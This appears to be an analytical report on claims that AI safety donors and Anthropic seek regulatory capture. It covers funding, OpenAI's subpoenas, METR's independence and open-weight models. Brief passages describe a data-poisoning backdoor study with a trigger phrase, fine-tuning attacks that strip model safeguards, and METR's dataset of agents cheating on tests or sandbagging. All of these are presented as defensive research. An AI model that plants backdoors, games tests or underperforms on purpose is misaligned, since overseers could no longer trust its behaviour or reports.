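In November 2025, Sacks shifted his criticism from Anthropic's lobbying to the donors behind safety organisations. He wrote on X that Americans had come to distrust AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires from effective altruism had paid to frighten them. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on technology and culture who has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI and their funders.

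### What the $1 billion counts

Weiss-Blatt's map has hundreds of entries. She traces much of their funding to Moskovitz; Jaan Tallinn of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum cryptocurrency network; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who went to prison for fraud at his exchange FTX. She says these donors have spent more than $1 billion, and that Open Philanthropy has given by far the most. She concludes that they built a top-down movement, not a grassroots one.

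The $1 billion covers work to "study or mitigate" existential risk, in Roytburg's words, so it includes grants for research, such as studies of why models misbehave, as well as for advocacy, such as advertisements. University laboratories and blogs appear on the map beside campaign groups. Without a breakdown, the figure doesn't show how much the donors spent on persuading the public or lawmakers.

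Some accusers have since claimed more than the figure supports. In September 2026, the conservative columnist Erick Erickson wrote in Townhall that Moskovitz alone had spent over $1 billion on "AI safety advocacy". Weiss-Blatt had attributed roughly that sum to four donors combined, and had counted research as well as advocacy. Erickson added that Anthropic's Claude had written nearly all of the column.

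The groups are easy to find because people in the field publish a directory of them, the *Map of AI Safety v2*. A commenter there pointed out that a post on Weiss-Blatt's site had used it. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes an attempt in spring 2026 to count the staff and annual spending of every safety organisation, almost entirely from public information. MATS, which trains safety researchers, commissioned the count and planned to publish the results. A count that separated research from lobbying and media work would be far more useful to both sides than the $1 billion figure.

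Sacks also needed to show that the money had changed public opinion. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides how much effective altruist donors spend there. A better test would compare the United States with other rich democracies where these donors spend little.

Americans' stated fears also weaken Sacks's claim that donors bought public opinion on AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a blog on effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's worries are cheating, bias and lost jobs, which "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, similarly found that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's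 *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Warnings about extinction might still have made people uneasy about AI in general, but the public gives low priority to the risk that the donors care about most.

The Inquirer describes mass persuasion as a recent change of strategy for safety groups, which have only lately begun to pay for popular videos. For about a decade, wealthy donors had concentrated on elite institutions, spending hundreds of millions of dollars to convince them that existential risk was a serious problem. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, planned to spend $100,000 a month on popular videos. ControlAI, a British group, paid for one YouTube collaboration in 2025 that drew 1.6 million views. Sacks could cite that video, but he was mostly describing a public campaign that had barely started.

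The claim that the donors influence officials is easier to defend. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that most concrete progress on the worst risks came from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples include government AI safety institutes, the draft European code of practice for AI models, companies' safety policies and controls on chip exports. He meant to correct people who overrate public argument. A critic could fairly find this behind-the-scenes work more worrying than a publicity campaign, which the public can at least see.

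The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German organisation with free-market liberal views, argues that billionaires' money shaped the research agenda, public discussion and political decisions, and it offers SB 1047 as perhaps the best example. Safety organisations sponsored that bill, but so did a progressive economic group with its own reasons. The money may have helped the bill reach Governor Newsom, but he vetoed it.

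In its reply to Fortune, Open Philanthropy also said that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks, but it did not say how much it spends on advocacy. Adelstein replied more directly that he thought the movement was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks claimed. He added that a risk is no less credible because some wealthy people believe in it.

Adelstein is right that the donors' wealth tells us nothing about how dangerous AI is. If a billionaire pays for a study showing that a bridge is unsafe, an engineer still has to check the bridge. But their wealth is relevant to the complaint that donors can influence which risks lawmakers consider. Lawmakers have limited time, and they may hear about extinction more often than about biased hiring software because donors paid for the meetings.

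### The OpenAI subpoenas

Three months before Sacks's post, OpenAI had made its own accusation about funding, against Elon Musk. Musk had sued to stop OpenAI from becoming a more conventional for-profit company. Several nonprofits also opposed the restructuring, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding them. In August 2025, its lawyers began serving subpoenas for documents.

One recipient was Encode, a group with three full-time employees that had sponsored SB 1047 under its earlier name, Encode Justice, and then SB 53. It had also filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in the lawsuit. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a sheriff's deputy served Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Encode received a separate subpoena.

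OpenAI asked about Encode's backers and any contact with Musk. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that the company also demanded all documents and communications about SB 53 or the bill's "potential impact on OpenAI". Calvin said the demand covered his correspondence with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

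OpenAI made a similar demand of the Midas Project, a watchdog with a single employee, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, sending each a 15-page subpoena. Johnston had published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on the company, and organised an open letter that more than 10,000 people signed. OpenAI wanted the name of every funder, the date and amount of each donation, and all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure. *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former employees, so complying fully would have given OpenAI the names of its critics.

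At least seven nonprofits said they had received subpoenas. OpenAI reportedly asked one of them, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, for its communications about SB 1047 and about AB 501, a bill that might have blocked the restructuring. It asked the San Francisco Foundation about ties to Mark Zuckerberg and Meta as well as to Musk.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas on X. He said Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit and its funding was not "fully disclosed", so OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. The other nonprofits also seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have had Musk's backing. Kwon called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on aligning it with other standards.

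Asking about Musk was reasonable, because he owns a rival AI company and a court might want to know if he had paid for briefs that supported him. The demand for communications about SB 53 is much harder to justify, because the lawsuit was not about that bill. OpenAI also had a reason outside the lawsuit to want those communications. While legislators were negotiating the bill, it had urged Newsom's office to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international agreements. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from key parts of the law.

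Calvin denied any link to Musk, saying that Musk did not fund Encode, was not behind SB 53 and had never spoken to the group. Johnston said that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". His organisation's tax filing showed income below $75,000 for the previous year. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI's representatives months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

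OpenAI got little from its document requests. Encode replied that it would not hand over any documents because Musk did not fund it, and by 10 October OpenAI had not responded. Johnston avoided producing everything OpenAI had asked for. The judge had allowed some inquiry into Musk's attempts to acquire OpenAI, but said in August that the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

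The requests still burdened the nonprofits. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Every insurer Johnston approached refused to cover The Midas Project against legal costs, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the requests would have a chilling effect and that he struggled to see how they were relevant to the lawsuit.

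OpenAI's theory is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's. Sacks thought the nonprofits served Anthropic and its donors, while OpenAI suspected Musk, who had endorsed Sacks's attack on Reid Hoffman. Both inferred from a small group's criticism that a competitor must be paying for it. OpenAI's legal demand for the records produced no public evidence of such payments.

### What the groups publish about their donors

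Kwon's complaint about disclosure points to a gap in American law. Most charities must publish an annual tax return, but they can leave donors' names out of the public copy. The smallest charities file only a brief notice. Private foundations have to list the grants they make, so outsiders can sometimes trace a gift through those lists. That doesn't work for gifts from individuals, or for money that passes through a pooled fund or a donor-advised fund (an account from which a donor recommends grants). So what the public learns depends mainly on what each group chooses to publish.

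Organizations vary widely in how much they disclose about their funding. The *Funders* page of Epoch AI, a research group that estimates models' training compute, gives the donor, month and amount of every gift of $70,000 or more. MATS's *Financial Transparency* even gives a value for free software from OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, names many of its donors but does not state how much each gave.

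| Organisation | What it discloses | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Donor, month and amount of gifts of $70,000 or more | Smaller donors |
| MATS | Cash and non-cash gifts, including OpenAI subscriptions worth an estimated $120,000 | Gifts from before it became independent, which appear on its former sponsor's page |
| METR | Names of many donors, and the fact that AI companies give it free model use | Amounts, donors behind pooled funds, and the value of the free use |
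| Encode | A denial of any Musk funding | Its full list of donors, according to Kwon |

Epoch AI reports on its website that it received $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, in April 2025 and another $22.7 million in October 2026. The amounts support the accusers' case by showing that one funder matters a great deal to Epoch AI, but Epoch AI's voluntary disclosure weakens that case.

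Grants for journalism deserve more scrutiny than most because readers seldom know who trained or paid a reporter. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025, and says that donors have no control over its reporting. Coefficient Giving's archive lists two awards totaling $3.7 million, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* (2026). Tarbell's claim of independence would be more convincing if every article supported by the money included the disclosure.

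### Whether shared funders bias the research

In October 2025, Krishnan asked how safety organisations could protect their technical work if they were filtering evidence, and why groups like Open Philanthropy funded most of the people who forecast AI timelines. He wanted a wider range of engineers and people from other backgrounds to make those forecasts. "It is hard to trust policy work," he wrote, when readers can see that somebody is selling them an ideology.

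A body of research can become biased in this way even if every study in it is honest. A funder who expects powerful AI soon will tend to hire and support people who share that expectation. Those people choose the questions, review one another's papers and recommend the next grants. A forecaster who concludes that AI will develop slowly may keep his grant but find fewer colleagues who want to build on his work.

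Mowshowitz answered that Open Philanthropy and funders like it pay for forecasts because nobody else will. He wanted the US government to do it, and regretted that the Defense Department had closed its Office of Net Assessment, which he considered the closest thing to a federal forecasting unit. He accepted Krishnan's challenge as valid for timelines and advocacy, but thought it applied much less to technical work. In his experience, safety groups handled evidence imperfectly but far better than most researchers. He granted that their beliefs affect which technical questions they study.

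His best evidence was an $863,143 grant from Open Philanthropy to Arvind Narayanan to develop a benchmark of how well AI can do AI research. Krishnan had named Narayanan among the sceptics he said safety organisations should engage with. A funder that wanted only alarming results would be unlikely to pay a well-known sceptic to measure the ability on which many alarming forecasts depend. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor had also led a panel at The Curve, the conference where Clark gave his speech.

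One grant can't show that the overall funding is balanced, though. Epoch AI's October 2026 award was about 26 times as large. The benchmark also addresses a question Open Philanthropy already considered important, so the grant is better evidence that the funder tolerates disagreement than that its priorities are broad. Mowshowitz declined to engage with Weiss-Blatt, whom Krishnan had also named, because he thought she often argued in bad faith. He may have good reasons, but his refusal excludes the best-known critic of the field's funding from the discussion he offered.

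Ó hÉigeartaigh also noted that investors were not the only people complaining about the safety movement's influence in Washington. AI ethics researchers, who tend to focus on present harms such as discrimination, had objected to its sway over the Biden administration too. They had no startups to protect, so their agreement with Krishnan on this point makes the complaint harder to dismiss.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect evidence. It analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than others of the same length, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. But a small cluster of organisations accounted for over half of the instances of commenters citing their own work. The study did not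 sort commenters by funder. Matching its data to published grants would show whether groups with the same donors mostly cite one another, which is close to what Krishnan suspected.

### Donors who own part of Anthropic

The donors' funding supports an accusation of regulatory capture only if they stand to gain from the rules their grantees support. Two of the largest donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first major funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million at a valuation of $623 million, according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025). Erickson's column wrongly credits Moskovitz with leading that round.

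Tallinn has disclosed little about the size of his stake. He told the Estonian newspaper only that several later funding rounds had substantially diluted the stake held by his investment company, Metaplanet. By September 2025, Anthropic's valuation had risen to $183 billion, nearly 300 times the 2021 figure, so even a much diluted stake could be worth a great deal. In 2024 he called Anthropic his most prominent AI investment.

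Moskovitz has gone further to separate himself from the profits. Protos, citing Forbes, reports that he and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes estimated that the stake was worth $500 million that November and later put it at no more than 0.8% of the company. Moskovitz said the shares were "entirely in our foundation" and brought him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation.

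Giving shares to a foundation removes the donor's private gain but, unlike selling them, leaves the foundation with a financial interest in the company. At the $965 billion valuation that Anthropic reached in May 2026, a 0.8% stake would be worth about $7.7 billion, and a 10% rise would give the foundation about $770 million more to spend. Groups that hope for grants from it would therefore have an indirect interest in Anthropic's success, whatever Moskovitz himself wants. Outsiders can't easily check the holding. The latest tax filing of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, reports $10.1 billion in assets but groups its private investments under general headings that do not mention Anthropic.

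Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Her holding, as disclosed in the company's 2026 prospectus, includes his stock options and restricted stock units, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

These ties are closer than the replies of 2025 suggested, and they are a good reason to want full disclosure. They explain less well why the donors fund AI safety. Wealthy donors had funded work on existential risk for years before Anthropic raised its first large round, so a wish to enrich the company can't be why they started, though it could be a reason they continued.

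The investments may also push safety organisations towards weaker regulation, the opposite of what Sacks feared. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates do not raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he saw a real risk that many of them were "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose solutions that would badly hurt them. If he is right, the rules might end up too weak. That would still count as capture under the test of Wei and colleagues, but it would hardly explain a regulatory frenzy.

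Some people in the movement do criticize Anthropic publicly. In the autumn of 2026, Encode's Calvin attacked the company over a leaked draft of a federal bill that would have preempted significant parts of state law. He also cited its huge computing deals and its abandonment of a commitment to pause unilaterally. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Amodei answered him at length. Encode had worked with Anthropic on SB 53, so the dispute is evidence that the two were allies on one bill rather than parts of one operation.

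Money from Anthropic's founders may soon matter more than money from its early investors. The seven founders have each pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* (2026), and their shares could together be worth as much as $200 billion once the company is listed. The pledges would then be worth up to $160 billion, or 160 times Weiss-Blatt's total for the whole field. Most of that may go to other causes, and the giving may be spread over many years. But even a twentieth would be $8 billion, enough to make people who got rich from Anthropic the main funders of groups that are supposed to criticise it.

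The prospectus shows that donor-advised funds already hold about 4.6 million Anthropic shares, worth roughly $450 million at the valuation Mint uses. Charities may eventually spend the money, but Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has irrevocable authority to vote the shares until the funds sell them. The claim that Anthropic money funds the safety movement was weak in 2025 but could be largely true by 2030.

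### METR's independence

Sacks returned to the subject in September 2026, after leaving the White House. Amodei had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that leading AI companies give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, and had named METR as an example. Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a cartel and wrote in the same post: "Stop pretending METR is independent when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff."

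The accusation matters for regulation as well as for Anthropic's reputation. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and Amodei wants Congress to require them nationally. Erickson described the fear that experts from nonprofits with the same donors would advise the regulator while METR inspected the companies. An evaluator that favoured Anthropic could then excuse faults in Anthropic's models and find many in a challenger's, even if the statute itself were fair.

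Sacks was right that the staff overlap. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) traces METR to a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano ran. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and its employees include people from Anthropic. METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises METR for disclosing this, but argues that the rules for accountants would probably force it to step aside, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest.

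METR's funding policy is stricter than Sacks's post implies. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* now rules out donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In an earlier fundraising post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

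AI companies give METR large amounts of free access to their models, which it needs for its tests. METR discloses this access but not how much it is worth. Paying for it would make METR less dependent on the companies. METR may be able to afford some of it, since it announced in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months.

METR's funding is linked to Anthropic's investors, but more narrowly than some critics claim. Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, alleged in a post that drew nearly five million views that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares ultimately fund METR. Protos reported the allegation without checking it. METR does not list Moskovitz or Coefficient Giving among its supporters, although Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in 2022 for the centre that then housed METR's team. METR does list the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs Tallinn's giving, and pooled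 funds whose original donors it does not identify. So METR very probably receives money from an Anthropic investor, but that investor is Tallinn, and METR does not publish the amount.

METR's other supporters have no obvious stake in Anthropic's success. They include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Audacious Project, a fund run from TED. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

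In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a better case than Sacks because his argument does not depend on anyone being dishonest. He examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that had published conditions for embedded evaluators. He found that people move freely between AI companies, effective altruist charities and the evaluators, and that billionaires fund the charities while investing in the companies. He applied METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew about every conflict would trust an assessment materially less, and asked readers to imagine evaluators of BP and Shell with the same connections.

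Most people would trust those evaluators less, so his comparison is persuasive. But it is a little unfair to METR, because readers will picture a charity funded by oil companies, whereas METR refuses company money and gets an unknown share of its budget from people who own small parts of one company. Bak-Coleman expects this objection and replies that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions. METR could test his claim by publishing the amounts. Few readers would worry if Tallinn's share were 2%, but more would if it were 40%.

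Anthropic's control over access seems a more serious problem than METR's donors. Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. The first agreement was to last eight weeks. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reports that METR's team received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications, though it can still remove narrow categories of information such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

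Those are good terms, but no one can be sure they will hold unless METR publishes a damaging report and still gets its access renewed. Its published work so far is mildly reassuring. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports while agreeing with the company that the risk was low. An evaluator protecting its access could have kept quiet about the method. A sceptic would reply that criticising the method does Anthropic little harm when the conclusion stays the same.

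### Company and industry money

The accusers' side is also well funded, and much of its money goes directly into politics. Its largest known fund is Leading the Future, a super PAC to which Silicon Valley executives and investors committed more than $100 million in 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Trump have attacked safety advocates as "doomers" who promote rules that favour Anthropic. Sacks has since launched his own AI super PAC.

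Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion total for the safety donors, spread evenly over a decade, would come to $100 million a year for everything, including laboratories, fellowships and academic posts. The super PAC's backers put up about the same amount for electoral politics alone. The safety donors have clearly spent more over the whole period, but in a single election cycle industry can match or exceed the safety donors' spending on politics.

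Lobbying sums are much smaller. In the first half of 2025, two technology trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet, each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying California's legislature. Two others reported $60,000 and $40,000, bringing the total to about $500,000 for all the bills the four groups worked on. Mowshowitz was struck by how small this was relative to the stakes. It was still more than six times The Midas Project's income for a whole year. Anthropic spent $910,000 on federal lobbying in one quarter of 2025, more than the four groups combined, so it was not an underdog, even if some of its nonprofit allies were.

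These filings leave out some of the influence that critics of safety organisations care about most. A foundation that pays for a policy fellowship, a forecasting project or a journalism course does not report it as lobbying. Nor does an investor who pays for a podcast or a think tank paper. An estimate of the safety side's spending on influence is therefore too low if it counts only registered lobbyists and super PACs, and too high if it counts every research grant as advocacy.

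In 2025, Anthropic's defenders could say that corporate money was mostly on the other side and that safety advocates relied on philanthropy. That defence became harder to make in February 2026, when Anthropic reportedly gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars was now funding a political campaign for rules it wanted.

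Anthropic's gift to Public First Action was about a fifth of what Leading the Future's backers had committed. Anthropic had an obvious reason to respond to a fund whose allies were attacking it by name, which explains the timing but doesn't change the company's interest. Wei and colleagues list campaign donations among the channels of capture and make no exception for donors who think they are acting in self-defence. Public First Action is also a nonprofit, and nonprofits like it generally don't have to name their donors in federal filings, as super PACs do, so voters who see its advertisements may not know who else paid for them.

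## Do safety advocates oppose open models and open research?

If safety rules stopped companies from releasing capable open-weight models, Anthropic and other closed laboratories would lose their cheapest competition. Yann LeCun accused them of wanting this two years before Sacks's post. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that he accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of "massive corporate lobbying". LeCun feared that a few companies would end up controlling AI, and thought openness was the best way to make it safe.

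LeCun repeated the accusation in November 2025. Anthropic had just reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack companies and government agencies with little human help. Senator Chris Murphy then called for tougher regulation, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. LeCun replied that Anthropic was using "dubious studies" to get open models "regulated out of existence", as quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

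The hackers had used a closed model, so their attack was an odd choice of evidence for a campaign against open ones. But Anthropic could see what they were doing and cut them off, though only after four intrusions had succeeded. No company could have done that if the hackers had been running a downloaded model on their own computers. Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on* relayed the view that open-weight models would eventually be capable of such attacks too. The incident gave people a reason to worry about open weights, but it did not show that Anthropic wanted to ban them.

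### Rules that threatened open releases

The accusation is harder to dismiss because some proposed rules could have stopped open releases. The licensing agency that Altman recommended in 2023 could have refused a licence to any developer that planned to publish its weights. SB 1047, which safety organisations sponsored in California in 2024, came much closer to becoming law.

SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Critics called this technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and AI researcher, wrote in Fortune that the "kill switch" would effectively destroy the open-source AI community. Astral Codex Ten quotes a writer who called her claim false and pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had backed her billion-dollar startup. Legislators had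 amended the bill so that the requirement covered only copies the developer still controlled, though Li would have been right about a rule that covered every copy of a model.

The ban on dangerous releases was a bigger obstacle. California's *SB 1047* would have prohibited developers from making a covered model available to the public if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The ban applied to closed models too, but their developers could reduce the risk by monitoring users and blocking dangerous requests. Open developers had to assume that someone would remove any built-in safeguards. The ban would therefore have been harder for them to comply with, although the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

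SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers and be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. People who already believed that safety advocates wanted central control of computing would have found this alarming.

Some safety organisations had supported rules that could have kept a powerful open model off the market. An early version of New York's RAISE Act had a similar ban on dangerous releases. The case against Anthropic is weaker, because the company asked Wiener to soften SB 1047 and most accounts say it never fully endorsed the bill.

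### Papers, tools and weights

Openness can mean publishing research, releasing software for studying models, or releasing a model's weights, and these affect a company's business in very different ways. People on both sides of the dispute talked about openness as if it were a single thing.

| What the company releases | What outsiders can do with it | Does Anthropic release it? | Does it compete with Claude? |
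|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Check a finding or build on it | Often | No |
| Tools and datasets | Test and study models | Sometimes | No |
| Model weights | Run, copy and change the model itself | Not for its main models | Yes, if the model is good enough |

Anthropic has a good record of publishing its research. In October 2025 it published a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training data. As few as 250 documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase, and larger models did not require more of them. Mowshowitz thought this was bad news for every developer, since each would have to check its training data more carefully. Because the study was public, Anthropic's competitors could use the warning as easily as Anthropic could.

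Safety groups also released tools. METR published MALT, a dataset of transcripts in which AI agents cheat on tests or deliberately perform badly, to help other researchers build monitors that catch them. In 2025, Anthropic released software for tracing how a model arrives at an answer, and a program called Petri that automatically tests models for bad behaviour. The tracing software worked on small open-weight models from Google and Meta, because outsiders had no access to Claude's weights. Safety researchers outside the large laboratories therefore have their own reason to want open weights.

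This openness about research doesn't answer LeCun's complaint, which was about rules on model weights. A company could publish every paper it writes and still lobby to stop its competitors from releasing models. Papers and tools cost Anthropic few sales and may attract recruits, whereas publishing Claude's weights would let other companies sell the same model. Anthropic's open research is a good reply to the lesser accusation that it hoards knowledge.

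In July 2025, the Trump White House published its AI Action Plan, which encouraged the development of open-source and open-weight models. In a statement the same day, Anthropic praised the plan's support for research on interpretability (how models work internally), on methods of controlling AI systems and on resistance to attack. It also discussed energy, government procurement, chip exports and state laws in some detail, but did not mention open models. A company that supported open weights would probably have mentioned them, though the omission is not evidence of opposition.

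### Public computing power

Anthropic welcomed the plan's continuation of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal pilot programme that gives researchers and students access to computing power and other resources. It said it had "long supported" the programme and was a partner in it. In California, safety organisations backed a similar project, the CalCompute public computing cluster in SB 53.

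SB 53 provides for a 14-person consortium to design the cluster, not build it, and report to the legislature by January 2027, after which the consortium dissolves. Universities and national laboratories get four seats, labour organisations three, and ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups another three. The last four are for technical experts, who could come from AI companies. According to the enacted text, even this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

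Support for public computing is some evidence that safety advocates wanted more people to take part in AI research. But Anthropic gave up very little by supporting it. A single training run above SB 53's compute threshold could cost over $100 million, and a university cluster shared among many projects is unlikely to produce a competitor to Claude. Academics with plenty of computing power would also still need models to study, and they can examine a model's internal workings only if someone gives them its weights.

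### Making open models harder to misuse

Some safety researchers have tried to make open releases less dangerous instead of preventing them. The main difficulty is that anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to comply with harmful requests that its developer trained it to refuse. A few hundred steps of this retraining, called fine-tuning, are usually enough to undo the safeguards.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge by removing it from the training data. They came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a nonprofit known for building open models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove material related to biological weapons.

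The filter worked in two stages. First, a program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. Then a small AI model read the flagged documents and decided which ones to remove. For their strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power they used for training.

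O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. On the standard test, a model could score 46% just by choosing the longest of the four answers, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a version in which the model never saw the four choices together.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models, fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose safeguards had been added after training, and did no worse on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues published the models and code, so others can repeat the attack.

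This result is encouraging, but it does not make open models safe in general. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone gave it the relevant text. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, helped with this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the text with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model might add little.

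The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which would cost around $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. A government or a well-funded criminal group could spend thousands of times as much and start with a far more capable model. Filtering would probably work less well against hacking, the danger behind LeCun's complaint, because a model learns much of what it needs for hacking from ordinary programming.

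The study shows that a government body concerned with AI safety was willing to help build and release open models. It is weaker evidence about the people who lobby for AI laws, since neither EleutherAI nor the Institute is a campaign group. It does give those people an alternative to restricting releases, which is to ask open developers to filter their training data.

### How SB 53 treats a developer that releases weights

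SB 53 has no separate rules for open-weight models. Under the act, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so a company that puts a frontier model's weights online must publish the same transparency report as it would for a closed model.

The act does not forbid the release, however serious the risks the company reports. It also drops SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Large developers must describe how they protect their weights from theft, but this duty covers only "unreleased" weights, so publishing a model does not violate it.

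A large developer must also follow its own safety framework, which is easier to write for a closed model. The developer of a closed model can promise to watch for misuse and suspend accounts, while an open developer has to rely mostly on what it does before release, such as filtering the training data. But SB 53 sets no minimum standard, so it would not stop an open developer from admitting in its framework that it cannot control the model after release and publishing the weights anyway. The admission might embarrass the company or help someone who later sued it.

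The act may be easier on open developers in some ways. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident starts when the developer discovers it, and open developers will discover fewer incidents because they cannot see how people use their models. The revenue threshold may also help them, since a small laboratory that gives its models away is unlikely to earn $500 million. It would not help Meta, because its advertising revenue counts toward the threshold.

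SB 53, the main state law Anthropic had endorsed when LeCun made his accusation, lets developers publish the weights of any model, so his phrase "regulated out of existence" does not describe it.

### The point at which a model is too dangerous to release

When Ó hÉigeartaigh answered Krishnan's criticisms of safety organisations in October 2025, he wrote that he was "partly sympathetic" to the complaint about open models. He thought it reasonable to say that AI models might at some point be too powerful to release openly, but it was "not at all clear" to him where that point was.

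Mowshowitz replied that a sufficiently advanced AI was obviously not safe to release openly. He said the difficulty was deciding how advanced is too advanced, and how uncertain people have to be about that threshold before they restrict releases in advance. He stressed that developers cannot take back a model once they have published its weights. He also complained that opponents of regulation had for years exaggerated how much modest rules would harm open source.

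The two men agreed on more than their tone suggested, since neither claimed to know where the limit was. Mowshowitz is right that releasing a dangerous model is a permanent mistake, because nobody can recover it. If a government delays a harmless model for six months, the developer can still release it afterwards. This difference is a good argument for caution near the limit, but it does not show that any particular model is close to it. Delay also hurts the open developer and its users, while closed laboratories keep selling their products.

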